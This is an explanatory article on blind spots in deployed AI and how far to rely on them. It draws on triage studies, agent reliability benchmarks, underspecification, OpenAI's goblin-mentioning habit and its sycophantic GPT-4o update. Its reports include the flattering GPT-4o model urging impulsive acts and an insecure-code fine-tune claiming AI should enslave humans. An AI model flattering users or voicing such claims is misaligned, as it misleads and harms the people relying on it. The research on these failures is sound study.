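# Blind spots in deployed AI systems and how far to rely on them

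## What is a blind spot in an AI system, and what is calibrated reliance?

A blind spot in an AI system is a kind of input or situation in which the system fails systematically and which its developer, its users or both have not identified. People now act on the output of AI systems in medicine, office work, programming and private life, so they have to decide how far to rely on tools whose faults nobody fully knows. Calibrated reliance means following a system where it is right and checking or overriding it where it is wrong.

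ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer medical questions, provides an example of a blind spot. It is supposed to show a banner for a suicide crisis line when a user appears to be at high risk. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from an imaginary patient who was thinking of suicide and had a method in mind. They sent sixteen versions that varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care, and the banner appeared every time. When they sent sixteen versions that included vital signs and laboratory results, the banner never appeared, although laboratory results have no obvious bearing on whether such a patient needs a crisis line.

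The failure was perfectly regular within this scenario, but the other six did not repeat the pattern. For a patient with suicidal thoughts after antidepressants had failed, the banner appeared sixteen times with the clinical data and only seven times without. In four scenarios it never appeared. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were inverted relative to risk, but the counts are less consistent than that. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 messages where the patient had identified a method, 23 of 96 where the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 where the thoughts were passive. "Erratic" seems a fairer word. The test also can't show which addition stopped the banner from appearing, because the longer messages contained examination findings, vital signs, a table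 of results and a line about the patient portal all at once.

### What separates a blind spot from other failures

A blind spot differs from random error because it recurs whenever a certain kind of case comes up. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Asking again therefore helps with random errors but not with a blind spot.

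Another such pattern appears in the main part of the same study, where the chatbot had to say how urgently a patient needed care. It sent patients with a stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis or a torn aorta to the emergency department in 128 of 128 tries. But in 28 of 32 tries, it told a patient whose asthma attack was not responding to an inhaler to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made the same mistake in 5 of 32 tries with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The medical magazine Pulse reported that the chatbot had under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure pools the asthma and ketoacidosis cases (33 of 64), though their error rates differ widely, and leaves out the 128 correct answers.

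A documented limitation is also systematic, but someone has identified and reported it. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can invent quotations and cite sources that do not exist, according to Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*. A user who has read the warning can plan for such errors but cannot tell from it which answers contain them. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "unknown unknown" for an error that a model makes with high confidence, typically because the cases it meets in use differ from those it learned from. Because the model's confidence gives no sign of the error, someone else has to supply the correct answer before it comes to light. An unknown unknown is a single error, whereas a blind spot is a kind of case, so a fabricated citation in an assured tone is an unknown unknown even though the general weakness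 behind it is well documented.

Misuse, in the ordinary sense, is also a different problem, because the harm comes from the user's intention. Someone who gets a chatbot to draft a fraudulent letter receives what they asked for.

A failure is a blind spot only for people who have not identified it, and the developer often knows about a failure when the user does not. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucination, the false but plausible output of language models. Most participants (82%) already knew about it. A few apparently learned of it from the questionnaire, and one of them wrote that every answer an AI had ever given them now felt insecure. Hallucination had been a blind spot for that participant until they saw the example, even though OpenAI openly warns about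 it.

OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after users complained that the chatbot flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. This suggests that users had seen, in ordinary conversation, the extent of a problem that the release process had not stopped.

Sometimes neither the user nor the developer can see a blind spot from where they stand. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 records of older people's care needs from a London local authority, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's conditions more directly and downplayed women's needs more often, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between the sexes. Both models date from 2024. Any one of the Gemma summaries might read well, and a social worker who sees only that summary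 has nothing to compare it with. A developer who checks summaries against their records one at a time could also easily miss the fault, because every summary leaves something out. Newer models may behave differently, but the fault would be just as hard to see from a single summary.

### How developers make and test a language model

Nobody can look these faults up, because developers train a language model instead of writing a separate rule for each case, as they might in conventional software. The model is a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make each prediction a little better. The result can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, developers show the model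 examples of good replies, then have it produce its own. Human raters, another model, or a program that checks whether code runs may score these replies. Further adjustment uses the scores as a reward signal, making the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. Developers mostly find out what the trained model does with a kind of input by trying it. A fault may also lie in the other software that a product such as ChatGPT Health puts around the model.

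An evaluation is a set of test inputs with a method for scoring the outputs. A benchmark is an evaluation that many developers share so that they can compare models. Both can mislead. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models of late 2025 on six widely used benchmarks of visual understanding, with and without the pictures. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, so much of what the benchmarks measured was skill at guessing from the wording of the questions. The researchers also asked models a separate set of questions about pictures that were never supplied, and the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. A person whose photograph of a mole fails to upload could therefore receive an assessment of it anyway.

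A failure rate depends on the format of the test as well as on the system. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to the ChatGPT Health study, reports that on the asthma case three models scored between 0 and 24% when they had to pick one letter, and 100% when they could answer freely. On the four case descriptions behind the 52% figure, the effect was reversed: under-triage was 17% in the original format and 50% in free text, although all the free-text "failures" had recommended care the same day. OpenAI made a related complaint to Pulse, that the ChatGPT Health study did not reflect how people typically use the product. This complaint has some force against the 52% figure but less against the missing banner, because the messages with and without laboratory results required the same answer format.

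Much recent use of AI goes beyond answering questions. An agent is a language model that developers connect to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop. It issues an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, often with nobody watching each step, so an error can affect many steps before a person sees any output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogues failures that escaped notice in one working system of this kind. The system's two operators, a human and an AI collaborator, first sorted the failures by which job had gone wrong, but gave that up because the same fault kept turning up in unrelated jobs. They then sorted the failures by how each error had escaped notice, which allowed a single check to protect every job. This matters when applying the definition of a blind spot, which refers to a "kind" of input or situation, because someone who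 describes the kind too narrowly will fix one instance and leave the rest.

### Trust, reliance and the four cases

Trusting a system is different from relying on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They connect the two through a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, make the same distinction for language models and note that people also rely on them to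 save time or reduce their workload. Asking users whether they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do with its answers.

People can rely on an automated system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit. Lee and See call the first error misuse, without implying bad intent, and the second disuse. In AI, these errors are now usually called overreliance, which means accepting wrong output, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct output. Ibrahim and colleagues also use overreliance to describe delegating a decision that should not be delegated at all.

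With output that is either right or wrong, and a user who either follows or overrides it, there are four cases.

| | User follows | User overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate override |

Suppose a telephone line for patients takes 100 calls, and for each one an AI system recommends whether to send the caller to the emergency department. It is right on 80 calls and wrong on 20. Because there are only two options, a nurse who overrides a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. Three nurses each work with this system.

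| Nurse's habit | Follows right output | Overrides right output | Follows wrong output | Overrides wrong output | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides every fifth one, whatever the call | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Overrides 20 that she has reason to doubt | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 92 |

(The second row gives the expected average result.) The system is 80% accurate throughout, but the number of right decisions ranges from 68 to 92. The nurse who overrides every fifth recommendation follows the system 80% of the time, which matches its accuracy. She still does worse than the colleague who never questions it, because most of the recommendations she overrides are correct.

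Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do. (For a model, the word has a narrower meaning, that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.) They add that trust should also have resolution, so that real differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to particular functions of a system and not only to the whole. Calibrated reliance needs all three, because users decide whether to follow or override a system one case at a time. Real decisions are harder to score than this example because a user's own answer may also be wrong, so researchers have built formal measures of appropriate reliance.

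A nurse who does not know about a blind spot lacks the reasons for doubt that the best of the three nurses used. Suppose all 20 errors fall on the 20 calls about worsening asthma. A nurse who knows this can check those calls and catch every error. If she does not know it and checks 20 calls at random, she will catch about four. The system is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what she knows about where it fails.

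She will usually know only part of it, so she needs epistemic humility, which means keeping her confidence within limits set by what she has reason to think she has not seen. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes one such limit explicitly. The operators added a failure to their catalogue only after they had found it and finished analysing it, so the catalogue leaves out any failure that is still undetected. Their five classes have covered each of the last nine incidents without change, which is decent evidence about the failures that are discovered but little evidence about the rest.

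The words "reason to think" matter in that definition, because someone who doubted everything equally would be like the nurse who overrides every fifth call. Useful humility is about something specific, such as an update to the system since the last test, or a kind of message that users send and testers did not. Suppose Ramaswamy and colleagues had sent only the sixteen messages without laboratory results. The banner would have appeared every time, and they would have been tempted to conclude that it appears whenever a patient has a method of suicide in mind. But people do bring laboratory results to a health chatbot, so a careful tester would have claimed only that the banner appears for this patient when the message describes symptoms alone.

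## Why do systems that solve hard problems fail at easy ones?

A language model can solve a hard problem and fail at an easier one because nothing in its training requires it to learn the easy skill first. This unevenness is called jaggedness, meaning that success on tasks people find hard does not predict success on tasks they find easy. Someone who sees a system solve a hard problem usually assumes that it can solve easier ones too, because this is a good way to judge people. Anyone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly add, but the same kind of inference is much less reliable for a language model.

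The image of a jagged frontier comes from an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues circulated their paper on it in September 2023, and a peer-reviewed journal published it in March 2026, according to Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants did 18 creative tasks for a new product, which suited the model. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study. Others had to combine a spreadsheet with interviews to solve a business case that the researchers had designed so that the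 model would fail. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* puts the loss at 19 percentage points, which matches the average loss across the two groups that used AI. The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 would fail it, so this figure measures how much using AI can hurt performance on such a task, but not how often such tasks come up. A newer model might solve the case. The experiment does establish that skilled people can do worse with a capable tool than without it, on a problem that more than four in five of them could solve alone.

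### What people infer from a correct answer

The experiment fixed which task each consultant did. In ordinary use, people choose which tasks to give a system, based partly on what they have already seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) worked out how this affects a model's performance. A benchmark gives each question *x* a fixed weight *p(x)*, so a model's score is the sum of *p(x)t(x)*, where *t(x)* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When people choose the questions, the weight becomes *h(x|f)*, which depends on what they believe about the model *f*.

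A model can therefore be at least as good as another on every question and still do worse in use. In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic, and its users soon realise this and give it nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its users conclude that it is good at mathematics and give it all three. If its questions are split equally among them, the second model gets two thirds right, while the first gets all of its questions right.

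To see how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw a model's answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. People left their estimate alone for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers favoured pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision. The revisions were regular enough that BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, could predict them fairly well. Its predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise after a wrong answer (a probability of 0.46) than after a right one (0.32).

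The researchers then compared these predicted beliefs with what eight models could do. GPT-4 matched the beliefs best, scoring 0.569, for a user willing to hand over any question the model seemed more likely than not to get right. For a user who demanded 99% confidence, it matched them worst, scoring 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. This may be true, but the eight scores at the 99% threshold range only from 0.379 to 0.392, rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and use BERT's predictions in place of people's actual beliefs. At 90%, GPT-4 still came first. The individual examples are more persuasive. Meta's Llama 2 correctly tracked a player through a series of position swaps in a football team, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second right.

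### No safe level of difficulty

If people cannot generalise well from single answers, they might still avoid wrong answers by asking only easy questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They gave 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, released between 2020 and 2023, questions on addition, anagrams, geography and science, and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it, and used 15 natural wordings for each kind of task.

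The models generally made more mistakes on questions that people find harder, but the researchers found no level of difficulty at which errors were consistently unlikely. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy (after an allowance for guessing in the science set). GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty and showed no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

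This makes the idea of jaggedness more precise, because models usually make fewer mistakes on easy questions but still make enough that someone who stops checking those questions will miss errors. Checking also helped less than one might hope. In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' outputs were correct. The only tasks where the models made few errors and people caught most of them were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are a favourable case because anyone can check that the letters match.

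The older models often gave no usable answer to a question beyond them, so the user could at least see that they had failed. The later ones, trained on human feedback, mostly gave a plausible wrong answer instead. Zhou and colleagues suggest that both patterns may reflect developers' aims. Benchmark scores count the total number of correct answers, so a developer gains as much from getting a new hard question right as from fixing an easy one. Training data may also lean towards difficult examples, and post-training has tended to penalise answers that sound uncertain. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the unevenness, though the researchers did not test it.

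The study by Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or work through a long chain of steps before answering. In a companion document, they list similar failures in four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which does reason in steps, but they call these examples anecdotal. Developers have since released several generations of models and may have fixed any of these failures. A list of what models got wrong in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what they get wrong now, and a user who learned then which tasks models could handle would have to learn this again.

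### The same task, five times

More recent evidence from agents shows a different kind of unevenness, in which a system can solve a task and then fail at the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. Its designers chose questions that are conceptually simple for people, who typically score above 90%. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that had passed a check for grading errors.

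They ran every task five times, turning off the deliberate randomness in text generation wherever the model allowed it. They then repeated the tasks with five paraphrases of each instruction, written with abbreviations and typos to resemble real typing. In further runs, they made tools fail, for example by timing out, or changed harmless details such as the date format.

Outcome consistency measures how far the repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

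1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. Its chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, if the runs are independent.

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.00001 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

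The two measures nearly agree for a good agent but differ completely for a bad one, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Using five runs also slightly overstates an erratic agent's consistency. An agent whose true success rate is 50% will sometimes get the same result in four or five runs by luck, so its average consistency score over many such tasks would be 0.2, not 0.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. A score of 0.85 could describe an agent that succeeds about 96% of the time on every task, or one that gives the same result every time on 85% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. A user would want to know which, but can't tell from the average.

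Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability, although the models' stated confidence now matches their real success rates more closely. They also find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of going about a task. A simpler explanation may be that some weak models score high for consistency only because the tasks are too hard for them. On the leaderboard, the four most accurate agents, which solved 75 to 80% of tasks, also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent, which solved only 17%, ranks fifth at 0.80, and most of its consistency must come from repeatedly failing the same tasks.

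Surprisingly, rewording an agent's instructions could do more harm than breaking its tools. The researchers measured robustness by dividing accuracy under each disturbance by ordinary accuracy, so 1 means no loss. Agents scored between 0.81 and 1.00 with failing tools, and between 0.76 and 0.96 with paraphrased instructions. The top-ranked agent scored 0.84 with paraphrased instructions. At that score, an agent that normally solves 75% of tasks would solve about 63% of the paraphrased ones.

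Part of the contrast comes from the test itself. The procedure injected a fault into 20% of calls, then retried those calls up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. About nine in ten faults cleared up, and only about 2% of all calls failed permanently. This is a mild test of how agents cope with broken tools, and the researchers acknowledge that their disturbances cover only some of what agents meet in practice. The sensitivity to wording is harder to attribute to the test's design. It was worse on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because an airline's booking system allows few actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request often takes the right one anyway. An agent that misreads one of GAIA's research questions can run a completely different search.

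Small failure rates add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will complete a 69-step task about half the time, but it can complete only 22 steps if it has to succeed 80% of the time. A claim about how long a task a system can handle means little without the success rate. A 50% success rate may be good enough for drafts that someone will read, but it is not good enough for issuing refunds.

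### Systematic or random?

Anticipating failures requires knowing whether a system fails on the same cases each time or on different ones. Average accuracy doesn't show this. For example, two agents could each attempt ten tasks many times and succeed 80% of the time overall, even if the first always solves the same eight tasks and never the remaining two, while the second solves every task on 80% of its attempts.

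| | Same two tasks always fail | Every task fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Share of error due to variance | 0 | 0.8 |
| Success if the majority of five runs decides | 80% | 94% |

The third row uses a measure from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

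Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The second agent then averages 0.8 on each task, which falls short by 0.2, so its squared bias is 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Together these make 0.20, its error rate, and variance accounts for four fifths of it. The researchers call this share "error-incoherence". (They used a squared measure of this kind for coding tasks and a related one, based on probabilities, for multiple-choice questions.)

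"The Hot Mess of AI" examines whether a very capable AI that went wrong would steadily pursue the wrong goal, which would show up as bias, or behave erratically. Its measurements are also useful for predicting errors. The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on questions about science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question.

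Variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained this by comparing answers to the same question that had longer or shorter reasoning than usual. The answers with longer reasoning were markedly more erratic, though about equally accurate. The length of a model's reasoning therefore helps predict how it is likely to fail, even when the question stays the same.

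Model size had a less uniform effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more erratic, or "incoherent", on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors overall. "More incoherent" means that randomness made up a larger share of the remaining error, so the total amount of randomness may still have fallen.

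These results suggest that failures on long tasks are mostly random, but that may not hold for every kind of task. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users is a plausible example.

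The other reason is that some of the variation counted as random could be quite regular. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers put different worked examples before the question each time and counted any effect of those examples as variance. A regular failure can look random in this way. With the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, for example, a tester who pooled all 32 messages from the patient who had a method in mind, without noting which included laboratory results, would have recorded a success rate of one half and an outcome consistency of zero. Some apparent randomness is therefore an unidentified blind spot, and the sensitivity to paraphrases in the Princeton study may include some of these blind spots.

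A system can have a blind spot without failing every time. Suppose it gets 5% of ordinary cases wrong, but 40% of cases of one particular kind. Nobody can predict which cases of that kind it will get wrong, but anyone who knows about the weakness can still send every case of that kind to a person.

### What each kind of failure allows a user to do

Once someone has identified a systematic failure, they can avoid or check the cases it affects, like the nurse who knew about the asthma calls. Until then, the failure is dangerous because repeating the question produces the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation. Asking a different model may not help either. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy overall, but models from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions. The errors clustered in questions that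 required reasoning about conditional probabilities or involved science that was still changing. A doctor who consulted two of these models on such a question might have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

When failures are random, there is no such list of cases to avoid. Users can learn how often a system fails, but only through repeated runs. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on one or more of three runs. Anyone who had tried one of these models only once, on a successful run, would have ranked it among the best.

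Hägele and colleagues also measured how much repetition helps by averaging groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, but bias did not change. In the table above, a majority vote likewise raises the erratic agent from 80% to 94% but does not help the consistent one. Repetition works for questions because a wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it. An agent that has already refunded the wrong amount cannot fix the mistake by repeating the refund and averaging the results, so tasks like that need a check before the agent acts.

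A user who encounters a failure will not know at first whether it is random. Rerunning the identical case several times gives a first indication. If the result varies, the user can change one feature at a time, such as the wording or the presence of a table, and check whether the failures correlate with it. If they never do, the user has some reason to treat them as random, but only with respect to the features they varied.

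## Why do developers fail to foresee how their own models behave?

A model can surprise its developers even though they know far more about it than its users do, and can read its training data, run it thousands of times before release and examine the numbers inside it. This happens because many different behaviours can fit the same training data and receive the same rewards. Tests show which behaviour a model has learned only if somebody thought to include cases where the possible behaviours differ.

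### Models that pass the same test and differ elsewhere

Developers often test a model on examples set aside at random before training. Such a test cannot expose a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason, because the shortcut works just as well on the examples set aside. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a program that diagnosed skin lesions by relying heavily on ink marks, which predicted the diagnosis well because they surrounded lesions that doctors had judged to be cancerous. The marks would be missing from a photograph of a lesion that no doctor had examined yet.

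In that case the data rewarded the wrong rule, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower. Often the data don't determine which rule a model learns. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that many models can do well on data like the training data, although only some have learned the intended solution. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on the examples set aside for testing. The developer then can't tell from the test score which of these models the process has produced.

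Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease to *β* others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early infections therefore grow at a daily rate of

*β* − 1/*D*.

Early case counts determine this rate but not *β* and *D* separately. For example, the rate is 0.3 if *β* is 1.3 and *D* is 1, or if *β* is 0.4 and *D* is 10. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 3% of the population is infectious in the first epidemic and about 40% in the second. The pair a program finds depends on where it starts its search.

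Something similar happened when the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines accidental details such as the numbers a model starts with. The copies scored 75.9% on average on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was of little use in predicting its score on altered ones. When the photographs were brightened instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so a developer could not easily have guessed which changes would matter.

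The researchers also trained ten copies of a program for detecting eye disease in diabetics, again varying only the random starting values at the last stage of training. They closely compared two copies, whose probabilities were about equally reliable for the four types of camera in the training data, but not for a fifth type. A clinic with the fifth type could have received the more or less reliable copy by accident. The evidence on skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy seemed to vary more between copies within some skin types, but chance could plausibly explain this for all but one type.

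The closest of these experiments to today's chatbots used the language model BERT. The researchers trained five copies on the same text, then adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions scored about the same on the standard test, but some associated professions with men or women much more strongly than others did. The correlation between a version's associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

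These models are tiny by current standards, and newer ones may differ less from copy to copy. However, a larger image model in the same study, trained on far more data, still showed the problem. This is hard to check in the largest language models because training several full copies to compare would be extremely expensive. The developer usually has one model and doesn't know how other copies would have behaved.

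### How one personality filled ChatGPT with goblins

Rewards can leave as much of a model's behavior unspecified as training data can. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a strange habit of the company's models to a reward designed for another purpose.

OpenAI first clearly saw its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so the company started checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few of these mentions asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

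Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, called "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its written instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

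To look for the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had given to the same tasks during training, some with the creature words and some without. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet goblins also appeared elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. This can happen because all the personalities run on the same model, so an adjustment made for one can change the others.

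A feedback loop may have made the habit worse. The reward made playful answers more likely, and some of them contained goblins. Developers then reused answers written by the model as examples of good replies for further training, which taught it to use the word even more. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins among the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

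OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions.

This explanation fits the evidence well, but the evidence is mostly correlational. OpenAI does not describe retraining the same model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test. The habit was also unusually easy to trace, because anyone can count mentions of goblins. If a reward accidentally made a model sound slightly too certain, that habit could spread in the same way, but searching for a single word would not find it.

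### When the test measures the same thing as the reward

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 partly on a reward that measured whether users liked an answer, which is not the same as whether it was good for them. The result was sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

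In one ChatGPT update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This seemed sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

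Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and training compares an honest reply with a flattering one.

| | Main reward | User rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Flattering reply | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The flattering reply earns the higher total reward once ratings count for more than about 29% of it. This can happen without either reward changing or being badly designed, so a developer who examined each one separately would find nothing wrong.

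OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it, but the test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. In its first statement on the update, quoted in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a user may enjoy being flattered but regret, a month later, a decision that the flattery led to.

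The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

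OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that did not depend on pleasing users. It promised to add one, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the other results look good. The new test should catch another sycophantic update, but only letting such concerns block a release might help with a problem that nobody has named yet.

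### Narrow training with broad effects

Goblins and flattery are easy enough to understand once explained, but it is much less obvious why a model trained to write insecure computer code would start praising Nazi ideology. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first made this result public in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

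Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code that had a security flaw, without any comment or warning. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming, claiming, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

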